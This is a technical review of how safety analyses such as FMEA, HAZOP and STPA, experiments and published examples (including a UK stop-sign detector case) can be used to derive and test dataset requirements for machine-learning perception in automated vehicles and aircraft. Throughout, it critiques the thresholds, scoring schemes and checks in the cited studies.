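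Schmitt and colleagues describe the method as proven. Applications by a method's own developers are good evidence that engineers can use it and that it needed the extra steps, but not that it finds defects a competent team would otherwise miss. Testing that would require a comparison, such as giving two teams the same dataset with planted defects but giving the worksheet to only one team.

### Thresholds without reasons

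A precise number in a data requirement may still be arbitrary. In Radlak and colleagues' example requirement, two independent annotators label every image and a third labels a random 10%. Under the verification plan, other suppliers receive 20% of the data. Radlak and colleagues say they chose both percentages arbitrarily and tell readers to replace them with values from a calculation of statistical significance.

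*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) derives requirements for a Level 2+ system, in which the car steers itself on certain roads while the driver remains responsible. The hazard arises on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The system wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. A cause tree traces the accident back to its possible contributing causes, one of which is a learning problem.

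Their derivation starts from a single requirement, that the vehicle use diverse sensing to confirm that it is inside its ODD, and then works through desired AI properties, the safety analysis, known insufficiencies, and protective measures on and off the vehicle. It produces nine requirements, most of them quantitative. For example, the module must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of operation, and its accuracy may vary by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas.

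The first two of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Another of the nine requirements is that the module compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the other half of the requirement allows only one. The two could be compatible if a "false classification" means a whole episode of error, but the requirement would then have to define an episode. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept, and it demonstrates the steps well, but the thresholds need their own justification before anyone copies them.

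None of the nine requirements concerns a dataset, even though the cause tree includes a learning problem. Checking the 2% limit requires verification data with enough driving on urban, suburban and rural roads. The labels must also record which road the car was really on. If they came from the same satellite positioning that misled the system, the test would count the error as a correct answer. A suitable data requirement would be that the road labels come from a source independent of the sensors under test.

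### Guide words for finding defects

A worksheet organises the defects that analysts think of but does little to help them think of more. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team looks for more by combining each property of a design with guide words such as "no", "less" or "wrong". For the cyclist data, "no" applied to night scenes might bring up the unlit riders, and "wrong" applied to class labels might bring up the people waiting at the lights. "Other than" applied to the camera leads to the van.

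Molloy (2022) adapts the method to perception systems and explains its choice of guide-word sets, which cover environmental effects and the ways machine learning can fail. It uses a partial analysis of a road vehicle to show how the results can inform design and verification. The guide words mainly concern optical sensing, but the paper also discusses other sensors.

The largest published collection of such prompts for cameras is CV-HAZOP, a computer-vision checklist with 1,469 entries. Each entry gives a location in the imaging chain, a guide word, a consequence and a risk. In *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023), Carter and colleagues use the checklist as the model for a "data FMEA" for aircraft software. They propose adding the expected effect on the learned model to each entry, then checking the dataset against the entries with serious consequences.

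Developers respond to a gap with a countermeasure, such as synthetic images or a new requirement on another part of the aircraft, and report any remaining gaps to the certification authority. The analysis comes before data collection so that it can direct collectors to the features that matter most for safety. The method covers nearly all the steps from defect to requirement, but it does not give a worked requirement with a threshold.

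For the same task, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (SCSC, 2026) uses 24 properties of data, including completeness, timeliness and fidelity to the real world. Hazards typically arise when a property is lost, so each property serves as a prompt for finding them. One of the newer properties, "Goldilocks", means having neither too much data nor too little. An earlier edition added the guide word "insufficient" to SCSC's HAZOP tables.

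How well guide words work still depends on the team using them. SCSC reports a 2020 HAZOP in which the facilitator realised that the team had overlooked some failure modes even though it was using the guidance's own prompts. The team had considered bad data that the system detected and rejected, but not what would happen if the rejection went on for a long time. Image datasets could have a similar problem. If a filter discards blurred images, and rain on the lens causes most of the blur, the filter will steadily remove rainy images from the dataset while working as designed.

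### FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and STPA

In their paper on dataset safety, Abbaspour and colleagues compare four analysis methods and assign each to stages of the dataset lifecycle. The cyclist entries below are invented examples.

| Method | Stages | Strength and weakness | What it might find for the cyclist detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Requirements, design | Searches broadly; laborious and qualitative | "No" plus "night": unlit cyclists are absent |
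| Fault tree analysis | Design, implementation | Logical, supports quantification; needs a known hazard | The car turns across a cyclist because the detector missed the cyclist and no other sensor intervened |
| FMEA and process FMEA | Design, implementation | Detailed and easy to act on; long, and misses interactions | The labelling guide excludes waiting cyclists |
| STPA | Requirements, design | Finds problems in interactions; needs expertise and yields many scenarios | Cars report a miss only after a near-collision, so most misses never reach the data team |

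System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers, including people, that issue commands and receive feedback, then identifies commands that would be unsafe. In the constructed entry, the data team is a controller that decides what to collect next based on reports from the road. These reports leave out every cyclist the car failed to detect but did not endanger. An FMEA would probably miss this problem because no single item has failed.

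A fault tree has the advantage of starting from the hazard, so every data defect in it is already linked to an accident. In an FMEA, the analyst has to establish that link in the effect column of each row. Fault trees also support quantification, but this is less useful here because engineers can calculate the probability of the top event only if they have probabilities for the causes at the bottom. A defect such as "the dataset contains no unlit cyclists" does not have a probability in the way that a broken wire does.

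Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods together. They base this on the known characteristics of each method rather than on a trial, and few teams will have time for four full analyses. For deriving data requirements, FMEA makes the best permanent record because each row has room for the cause, the requirement, the owner and the result of the check. It is weaker at finding defects, so a short HAZOP session beforehand is probably the most valuable addition.

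Their table does not list the requirements stage for FMEA. That seems too narrow, given that Torc's worksheet begins with the data requests.

### What "occurrence" can mean

An FMEA usually rates each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, with 10 the worst. Occurrence made good sense for the parts and factory steps that the method grew up with. A drill sometimes makes a hole in the wrong place, and an engineer can count how often. The shortage of unlit cyclists in release 3 is a systematic defect. It has no random failure rate: it is either in the dataset or not, and every car that runs the trained detector is exposed to the consequences. Four analysts asked to score its occurrence could reasonably score four different things:

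- how likely it is that the defect exists, before anyone has looked;
- how often the collection process produces such a defect, for instance in three of the last eight releases;
- how often a turning car meets an unlit cyclist;
- how often the detector misses one.

For a process row, the frequency across releases is close to the original factory meaning. For a dataset row, it is better to measure the last two separately. Suppose one night-time right turn in 500 involves an unlit cyclist, and the detector fails to find the cyclist in time in 30% of those cases. The detector then misses an unlit cyclist in 6 of every 10,000 night-time right turns. The 1-in-500 figure is hard to obtain because, as Burton warns in general terms, nobody knows the true distribution of triggering conditions on the road. But even an uncertain estimate of how often the failure occurs is more useful than a score of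 4 for a quantity that nobody has defined.

Torc's 2025 worksheet kept the standard occurrence column. Schmitt and colleagues later wrote new criteria for all three ratings to resolve ambiguities that arose when engineers applied the traditional ones to machine learning. Carter and colleagues put off probabilities until data become available. The SCSC guidance encourages each project to develop its own way of assigning severity and likelihood and combining them into a data safety assurance level. That level sets how rigorously a team must demonstrate the data's properties, so a high rating requires stronger evidence.

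Analysts can also screen hazards without using frequency. In the hands-off driving case, Abbaspour and colleagues rate the same event twice. The ISO 26262 analysis combines severity, exposure and controllability, and gives "QM", the class below all the automotive safety integrity levels. The ISO 21448 analysis uses only severity and controllability, and since neither is zero, the remaining risk must be assessed. Analysts therefore can't drop a condition merely because it is rare. The team uses frequency at the end, when it compares test results with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres.

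The detection rating measures how likely the existing checks are to catch the failure before release. A test on labels made with the same faulty guide cannot expose the mislabelled cyclists, however many images it uses, so more testing of this kind should not improve the rating. Analysts should count only checks that do not share the defect, such as re-annotation under a corrected guide.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

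Traditional FMEA multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000, and teams deal with the highest numbers first. Torc's worksheet keeps this column. But the ratings are ordinal, meaning they give an order without measuring the distance between ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such ratings has no definite meaning. The calculation for the night-time turns was valid because it multiplied real proportions.

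Very different rows can therefore have the same RPN. A defect that could kill a cyclist, with severity 10, occurrence 4 and detection 3, has an RPN of 120. So does needless braking on an empty road, if its scores are 4, 5 and 6. A team can also halve an RPN without collecting any new images, by adding a check that improves the detection score from 6 to 3, but the check doesn't make cyclists safer unless someone repairs the defect it finds.

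In 2019 the American and German automotive industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with an "action priority". Analysts still give the three ratings, but they look up the combination in a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity. The table rates the first of those two rows high and the second low. For a high-priority row, the team must either improve its controls or record why the existing ones are adequate.

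This is a clear improvement, but it cannot fix a badly defined occurrence score. Suppose the row for unlit cyclists has severity 10 and detection 5. An analyst who scores how often cars meet such cyclists might choose 2, which the table rates medium, while one who scores how often the detector misses them might choose 8, which it rates high. Both have followed the handbook. For any dataset defect that could plausibly kill someone, it is safer to demand a data requirement or a written justification, whatever the occurrence score.

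## Experiments and models that link triggering conditions to missing data

The coverage row for unlit cyclists is based on the assumption that the detector misses them because the development data contain so few. Engineers can test whether darkness causes misses and whether a miss leads to an unsafe turn, but they usually don't test whether the shortage of data is to blame. The cause may instead be that the camera records too little light to show a cyclist at all, in which case adding night images will not help much.

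### Listing the conditions that could defeat a function

As *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) summarises, analysts usually define the ODD first, then identify conditions that could impair the system, build scenarios around them and test concrete versions. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies these steps to a mobile robot that brakes for obstacles. The robot drives at 50 km/h along a one-way road towards a stationary object, in clear weather on dry asphalt. With a one-second response time and braking at 5 m/s², the paper's safe-distance formula gives about 40 m.

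They split the function into sensing, the algorithm that turns lidar measurements into a map of obstacles, the decision to brake, and the braking itself. They then add conditions to the scenario one at a time from a database that runs from broad categories, such as weather, down to entries such as heavy snow. For each condition, developers and domain experts discuss which part could fail, how severe the result would be (S0 to S3) and how often the condition occurs (E1 to E4). Three of their entries are:

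| Condition | What could fail | Rating | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | Sensing: the lidar's range drops below the distance to the obstacle | S2, E1 | Add radar |
| Heavy fog | Sensing: fog particles look like objects, so the robot brakes for nothing | S1, E2 | Improve the algorithms; add other sensors |
| Heavy rain | Braking: the wet road lengthens the stopping distance | S2, E1 | Detect rain and allow more distance |

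None of these measures involves collecting more data. The robot appears to map obstacles directly from filtered lidar points, so it has no training set to improve. The rain entry would be the same for a robot with a learned detector. If wet asphalt reduced the robot's deceleration to 3 m/s², the safe distance would grow to 57 m, however well the robot detected obstacles.

Discussions like these depend on who takes part. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) makes the search more systematic with two ontologies, which are structured lists of concepts and the relations between them. One covers sources of trouble: things the vehicle must respond to, things it should ignore (such as leaves), and weather and light. The other covers the stages of perception, such as the reflection of a laser pulse or the classification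 of an object. Analysts combine each source's properties with each stage and assume the worst case. For instance, they combine an obstacle's surface material with laser reflection and arrive at a carton that reflects very little light. They then assign each condition to one of four probability classes and one of four criticality classes.

Xing and colleagues applied the method to their own self-driving road sweeper, which uses a camera to recognise pedestrians and two lidars to detect other obstacles. They drew 87 triggering conditions from seven sources. They staged 20 of these on a campus road, and 15 changed the sweeper's behaviour. Two led to near-collisions in which a safety driver intervened, six to risky manoeuvres, five to hesitant braking and two to odd but harmless behaviour. That proportion is high, but the team chose conditions it considered typical, so the other 67 might have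 less effect.

### More data, a redesign or a narrower ODD

The sweeper's failures need different remedies. The camera failed to recognise a skateboarder, a person squatting by the road and a person whose legs were behind traffic barrels. The lidar reported each of them as a static obstacle, so the sweeper tried to drive around them instead of stopping. More images of people in these postures might solve this, as might a redesign that makes the sweeper stop for any unidentified object about the size of a person.

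In another test, the lidar missed a thin rod sticking out over the road because it had only 16 channels and the team had mounted it low to detect kerbs. Training data cannot make up for points the sensor never records. When leaves partly covered the camera, the sweeper kept driving because it had no effective way to check whether its sensors were working, a flaw that also calls for a redesign.

A useful test is whether a person could recognise the object in the recorded data. If not, the team needs a better sensor or a narrower ODD. If a person could recognise it but the dataset has few such examples, collecting more is a reasonable first step. If the dataset already has plenty, the problem is more likely to be in the labels or the model. Narrowing the ODD works only for conditions the operator can avoid or the vehicle can detect in time. For example, an operator can keep a sweeper in its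 depot during heavy snow but can't keep skateboarders off a campus.

The dataset team should not make this choice alone. Patel and Jung (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the case where an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its input space. Engineers must identify such a case and report it to the developers of the larger system.

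If a triggering condition calls for more data, it becomes a row in the coverage table. Xing and colleagues identify the condition but go no further, so I invented the row below to extend their skateboarder test.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A person on a skateboard ahead of the sweeper |
| Item | Development data, release 2 |
| Failure mode | Only 6 of 9,000 annotated pedestrians are on skateboards |
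| Cause | The collection plan mentioned only people walking or standing |
| Effect | The camera misses the skateboarder, the lidar reports a static obstacle, and the sweeper steers into the person's path |
| Requirement | The development data shall contain at least 400 different skateboarders within 20 m (provisional) |
| Check | Count them; compare the miss rate on other skateboarders before and after retraining |

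Someone has to count the skateboarders in the dataset to link a triggering condition on the road to a failure mode in the dataset. If the count had been 900, the sweeper would still have a problem with skateboarders, but the reason listed in this row would be wrong.

### Estimating a condition's effect in simulation

Conditions rarely occur alone on real roads. Dark streets also tend to be emptier, and drivers may go slower, so a comparison of night drives with day drives mixes several effects. Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, a lecture from the German Aerospace Center, uses causal inference to separate them. Analysts draw a graph of which variables influence which. They then estimate what would happen if someone set the condition directly and left everything that normally accompanies it unchanged:

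E[φ | do(X = x)] = Σ P(v) × E[φ | x, v], summed over all values v

Here X is the condition, φ measures how critical the traffic situation became, and v stands for the other variables to adjust for, such as speed. The average causal effect is this expected value with the condition present minus the value with it absent. The relative effect is the ratio of those two values.

The graph determines what the team must record. The test car must be able to measure every variable in it and sort the measurements into discrete values. It must also recognise the relevant situation while driving so that it can start recording, and the team needs enough data to estimate the probabilities in the graph. If the team wants to estimate only one effect, it can leave out variables that the adjustment does not need. These requirements are for estimating an effect, not for training a detector, but a dataset team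 can learn from them because nobody can adjust for street lighting afterwards if the recordings don't include it.

Neurohr tried the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car with a front camera and a YOLOv4 detector drives straight through a junction while a cyclist turns left, ignoring the car's right of way. Neurohr drew 900 combinations of speeds, positions, parked cars and weather, and measured the acceleration (in practice, braking) needed to avoid a collision.

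| Comparison | Average effect | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low rather than high local light | 0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| Static object blocking the view, rather than none | 2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| High rather than low precipitation | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

The figures for light imply that the required braking rose from about 3.0 to 3.9 m/s². Rain had no effect because, as Neurohr points out, CARLA does not implement it. An engineer who saw only the number might remove rain from the list of conditions. A team therefore needs evidence that a simulator reproduces a condition's effect on the sensor before it relies on a null result.

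The large effect of a blocked view shows that the condition matters for safety, but it gives no reason to collect more images, because parked cars would hide the cyclist from a perfect detector too. To separate the effect of the blocked view itself from that of detector errors, a team could repeat the runs with the true positions of all visible objects in place of the detector's output. Any effect that remained would not be caused by the detector.

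### Searching recorded drives for unlisted conditions

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) looked for new triggering conditions in real lidar recordings, most of them from European highways. They began with a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Two experts chose its seven variables. In their graph, a missed object depends on occlusion, truncation (part of the object lies outside the view) and reflection. Reflection depends on the road surface and the light, which both depend on the weather.

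They learned the network's probabilities from 80% of the data and searched the rest for improbable outcomes. For each test object, they looked up the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome, such as a miss with no occlusion. The object's p-value is roughly the share of training objects whose outcomes were at least as improbable. If more than 5% of the objects in a scene had p-values of 5% or less, the experts examined the scene for a condition missing from the network.

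For missed objects, the experts suggested a new condition in 33 scenes and found none in another 29. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, in 20 scenes each. Adee and colleagues then added some of the suggested conditions to the network and recounted the surprising scenes.

| Change to the network | Change in surprising scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
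| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Highway or urban setting affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving and so on) affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |

The network predicts misses better when it includes traffic density, but this does not prove that dense traffic causes them. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third, missing variable could be responsible. The sample size is also unclear, since they describe it as around twenty thousand instances but later count about 200,500 data points.

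Two of the findings concern the dataset more than the driving conditions. Only 863 of those data points, about 0.4%, were urban, so the experts could not reach a conclusion about the setting. This is a coverage defect for a car that will drive in cities. The experts also suspected errors in the ground-truth labels for eight of the scenes. A team that treated every surprising scene as a triggering condition might collect more recordings when it should be correcting labels.

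The method cannot show that a list of conditions is complete, as Adee and colleagues acknowledge. It works best when the test data contain rare scenes that the training data lack, which is unlikely when both come from a random split of one collection. A condition missing from both parts will never produce a surprise. Working from an ontology avoids this dependence on recordings but still leaves many combinations of conditions to examine. The sweeper's 87 conditions form 3,741 pairs, and the robot study added only one condition at a time. In a safety case, describing how the team searched for conditions and how it will add more after release is more honest than claiming that it found them all.

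### How many rainy recordings a test needs

A team that suspects rain is a triggering condition also needs enough rainy data to test this. Patel and Jung studied lidar detectors that combine four networks and reject any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They aimed to limit the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. When they chose a threshold to keep this share within 10% in clear weather and used it unchanged in rain, the estimated share rose from 9% to 17%. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

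Frames from one 20-second recording show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent evidence. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of their 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. Neither KITTI nor nuScenes, another public driving dataset, had enough recordings to show that the detectors met even a 1% limit. By their formula, with an error probability of 2.5% per test, showing this takes at least ln(0.025) / ln(1 − 0.01), or 368, independent recordings, all without a wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has 24 daytime recordings with rain.

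This gives a reason to require at least 368 separate recordings in rain in a coverage row for verification data. The true requirement would probably be higher, since any error increases the number needed.

A target like this also needs a limit on misses, because each correct detection that the system rejects is a car missing from the motion planner's input. When the analysis counted frames, the transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections.

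### From an accident rate to a permitted miss rate

To decide whether a measured miss rate is too high, engineers need a limit that follows from the vehicle's safety target. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an acceptable risk of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, based on the US accident rate. It writes the risk as a sum over perception failures. Each term multiplies the probability of the failure by the probabilities that it happens in a dangerous situation, that the vehicle cannot control that situation, and that harm of a given severity follows.

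One study estimated the probability of a dangerous situation from recorded highway traffic. In simulation, it made the following car blind to the vehicle ahead for a set time and counted how often it crashed. For misses lasting one second, the study divided the acceptable risk among distance bands. The limit is 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour at 25 to 50 m, or one in about 170,000 hours. At 175 to 200 m it is 1.56 × 10⁻³, or one in about 640 hours. A separate collision model limits position errors to 17 m and speed errors to about 10 km/h, assuming that an impact at a speed difference of up to 50 km/h is acceptable.

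These limits show where a dataset needs the most evidence. A team could slice its verification data by distance and make sure the 25 to 50 m band has the most. The absolute numbers call for more caution because Yu and colleagues leave out false positives. They do so because braking for a phantom object carries little collision risk in their model, but this is harder to accept when another vehicle is close behind.

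Their check of the result also compares different units. They tested a tracking algorithm on 5,793 frames, repeatedly altering the detections it received, and reported 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ misses per frame. They conclude that this meets the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but at ten frames a second, their figure amounts to about five missed frames an hour. The hourly limit applies to misses that last a full second, so comparing the two would require knowing how often missed frames are consecutive. At that frame rate, the test set also covers less than ten minutes of driving.

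### Removing labels on purpose

The most direct way to test whether a dataset defect causes errors is to create the defect, retrain the detector and measure the difference. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label*, using KAIST, a dataset of paired visible-light and thermal images. They deleted 30%, 50% or 70% of the pedestrian boxes from the training data, mostly smaller ones, to imitate annotators who overlook small or partly hidden people. They then trained a standard detector with the remaining boxes. The miss rates below are averages over a range of false-alarm levels.

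| Training boxes deleted | Miss rate, all | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58% | 7.95% | 6.95% |
| 30% | 13.89% | 15.50% | 10.88% |
| 50% | 19.27% | 21.16% | 15.66% |
| 70% | 31.87% | 33.73% | 27.81% |

This is strong evidence for the causal claim in a labelling row, because only the labels changed. The miss rate also rose on LLVIP, a dataset of low-light scenes, from 6.01% with all the boxes to 17.77% with 70% of them deleted.

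An experiment like this can also supply a tolerance for missing labels, which a desk analysis cannot, but the steps in which this one deleted boxes are too coarse. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) found that the original labels of Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, lacked 11.1% of the visible objects in its validation images. If the miss rate on KAIST rose linearly up to the 30% step, deleting 11% of the boxes would add about 2.3 percentage points. Nobody has shown that the rise is linear, so a team would need to repeat the experiment with 2%, 5% and 10% of the boxes deleted. The team should also report the miss rate by pedestrian size, because the deleted boxes were mostly small and the miss rate may rise more for distant pedestrians than it does on average.

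As an alternative to relabelling, Lee and colleagues developed a training method that fills in missing labels with the model's own confident predictions. With 30% of the boxes deleted, it reduced the miss rate from 13.89% to 8.56%, close to the result with complete labels. With 70% deleted, the miss rate was still 23.52% even with this method. However, a rival method, Calibrated Teacher, raised the miss rate from 7.58% to 9.87% when the labels were complete.

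There is less evidence on how other labelling errors compare. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) describes an experiment that assigned random wrong classes to 20% of the objects in a part of KITTI. Wrong classes and badly placed boxes had a comparable effect on overall performance, but an analyst cannot determine from this result which error causes more missed pedestrians in a particular slice.

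### Testing a coverage row

Analysts often infer coverage defects from patterns in a model's errors. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) noticed that two detectors rarely predicted small pedestrians, and attributed this to the lack of small objects in the training data. That is plausible, but small pedestrians also occupy fewer pixels, so they would be harder to detect even with plenty of examples.

A removal experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a team has 40,000 images, of which 2,000 are rainy. It trains one detector on all the images, one without the rainy images, and, to control for the smaller dataset, one without 2,000 randomly chosen dry images. The team trains each version several times, because results vary between runs, and measures the miss rate on separate rainy recordings.

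If the miss rates are 9%, 16% and 9.5%, the rainy images clearly matter and the row is sound. If they are 15%, 15.5% and 15%, the existing rainy images make little difference, and the team should examine the sensor, the labels and the variety of those images before paying for more.

A team with no rainy images has to test their effect by adding some. It can film a small pilot batch in the rain, add half the recordings to the development data, and check whether the miss rate falls on the other half.

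## A derivation on paper: data requirements for a stop-sign detector

Experiments like these start from a suspected defect. One published example instead starts from a vehicle's safety requirements and works down to the dataset. The example is a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car on UK roads, which Hawkins uses to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800 and Paterson and colleagues use to illustrate AMLAS. The two texts amount to one example because Hawkins also co-wrote the second and they share most of their numbers. The example is unusually complete, but it is an exercise. Hawkins describes a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times, and the only test result in either text is one graph.

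### Three safety requirements

The derivation starts from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, which Paterson and colleagues suggest setting by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Engineers combine this with the number of signs the car will pass to get the permitted chance of missing any one of them. They then consider the frame rate, how many detections the car needs before it acts, and the distance it needs to stop comfortably on a bad road. Neither text gives values for these steps, so readers can't check the results:

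- **SR1:** The detector finds stop signs on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 m.
- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, the probability of detecting one is less than 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** The detector places stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

The 95% in SR1 could apply to each sign or to all signs together. At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, a car covers 80 m in about 179 frames, so a 5% allowance for each sign permits about nine missed frames, which is probably harmless. But if the figure is an average over all signs, the detector could miss one sign in twenty in every frame of the approach and still comply. Paterson and colleagues write "any stop sign", which suggests the safer, per-sign reading, but Hawkins writes only "stop signs".

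SR2 above follows Paterson and colleagues. In Hawkins's version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this permits a detector that reports nonexistent signs in 98% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the detector must avoid false detections in more than 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that still allows about 18 false detections a minute, so the car must ignore detections that last only a frame or two.

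### One score in place of three

Both texts then translate the three requirements into a single model requirement, MLR1, which calls for a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. The argument is that mAP combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes, so a suitable threshold can represent an acceptable trade-off between them.

But SR1 does not permit a trade-off. Suppose a detector finds 91% of the stop signs, ranks all of them above its false alarms, and never finds the other 9%. Its average precision is 0.91, so it meets MLR1, yet it misses almost twice as many signs as SR1 allows. It could miss even more in the car, where it uses a single confidence threshold, because average precision covers the whole range of thresholds.

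Another problem is that mAP averages over classes. If a team averaged over 43 kinds of sign, a detector with an average precision of 0.915 on 42 of them and 0.30 on stop signs would have an mAP of 0.90. MLR1 makes sense only if the team calculates the score for stop signs alone.

Both texts say engineers should justify the threshold by calculating distances from the video and showing that a box overlap poor enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates SR3. This would show that MLR1 is no stricter than necessary, but a safety argument needs the converse, that any position error above 1.2 m also causes a failure under MLR1.

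That converse is unlikely to hold for distant signs. A sign 80 m away might appear 10 pixels wide and high. If the detector draws an 11-by-11-pixel box around it, the intersection over union is 100/121, or 0.83, which is easily enough to count as a match. But a system that judged distance from the size of the box would place the sign at about 73 m, 7 m too close.

Keeping three model requirements would be safer: recall within 80 m at the threshold used in the car, the rate of false detections in frames without a stop sign, and position error in metres. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, takes a similar approach with an aircraft system that warns taxiing pilots about "No Entry" signs. The system's fault tree allows the learned component to miss signs with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, after adjustment for the number of signs and the length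 of the flight. The component has a window of 12 images to confirm each sign, and Pai uses these figures to derive a limit on the probability of a miss in each image.

The limit depends heavily on the confirmation rule. If misses were independent and the 2 × 10⁻⁴ applied to a single sign, the model could miss the sign in 49% of images if one detection confirmed it, but in only about 8% if the rule required seven. Misses in successive images of the same sign are rarely independent, so the real limits would be tighter. Neither text states the confirmation rule behind the stop-sign detector's 95%.

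### Five data requirements and their checks

The second model requirement, MLR2, extends the 0.90 threshold to six features. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high, and glare can be absent or come from an angle of 0, 30 or 60. Ambient light is normal, bright or dark. A sign can be fully visible, or 10% or 50% hidden, and its damage can be absent, minor or severe. MLR2 does not include distance, although SR1 depends on it.

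The team uses the four AMLAS criteria to derive five data requirements from MLR1 and MLR2. Hawkins reports that the dataset contains about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all from German roads, with 20% of each class set aside for internal testing.

| Data requirement | How the team checks it |
|---|---|
| DR1: Images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | The camera differs, but has comparable performance and identical resolution |
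| DR2: All signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Look for German signs that do not apply in the UK and remove them |
| DR3: Each box contains the entire sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the annotators and inspect a random sample of boxes |
| DR4: Every UK road sign has an equal number of samples | Merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
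| DR5: Samples represent each viable combination of the six features | Map the images to the features, then add synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain |

Traceability works as intended in one case in the table. DR5 exists because of MLR2, and the check revealed a specific gap that the team could fill. The other checks are less convincing.

In a footnote to DR1, Hawkins says that images should reflect where the camera is mounted on the vehicle, but the check covers only performance and resolution. DR3 has no sample size or permitted error rate. It also restricts the shape of each box but does not require every sign to have one, so a dataset with hundreds of unlabelled stop signs could pass.

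The five data requirements leave out some data needed to test the safety requirements. A team can't measure SR2 without frames that contain no stop sign, and it can't test SR1 properly without signs at known distances up to 80 m. No data requirement mentions either. The five requirements also don't cover the data used to train the network that Hawkins's team starts from, which had already learned to perceive roads for an autonomous truck. Any defects in that data could carry over to the new detector.

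### German images for a British car

Removing German signs makes every remaining image comply with DR2, but it does not add missing signs. For example, school crossing patrols in the UK hold up a round yellow sign that reads "STOP CHILDREN", which a collection of German road signs would not include. DR2 only limits what the images may show, so the car needs a requirement that specifies which signs they must include.

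DR4 comes closer because it refers to a list of UK signs, but the two texts use different lists. Hawkins uses the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016, which legally defines UK signs, while Paterson and colleagues use the Highway Code, which illustrates only some of them. Under either list, a sign with no images would violate DR4 unless every other sign also had none. The check reports classes that are under-represented in the German data but doesn't report UK signs that are missing from it.

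Merging the wildlife warnings does not satisfy DR4 either. Suppose five of these signs have 200 images each and all other signs have 1,000 each. After the merger, each class has 1,000 images, but the detector still has only 200 examples of each wildlife sign. The merger could be reasonable if the car would react to all five signs the same way. The team should then change DR4 to require equal numbers of images for each *response*, and explain why.

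It is also unclear why the numbers should be equal. Paterson and colleagues mention the danger of confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign, and these look so alike that the detector may need more examples of them.

In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both problems. They combined sign images from around the world into 454 categories and tested 19 models on cropped signs. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, was right 92.6% of the time overall but only 83.8% on categories with fewer than 40 test images, which also had few training images.

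The models performed better on unfamiliar regions. Zhao and colleagues retrained them for each of ten target datasets, leaving out the target dataset and, except for one worldwide collection, everything else from its region. Average accuracy was still between 88% and 94%. German and UK stop signs look almost the same, so a detector could probably learn the stop sign itself from German images. But Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on data from many other countries, and the test measured how well they recognized signs from a shared list of categories. A detector trained only on German roads has no category for a sign that Germany doesn't use.

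### What the dataset probably was

Neither text names the German dataset, but its size matches the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe in *Man vs. Computer* as 51,840 images in 43 classes. However, the benchmark has a single class for wild animals, so it could not have needed the merger. That step may have been invented for illustration.

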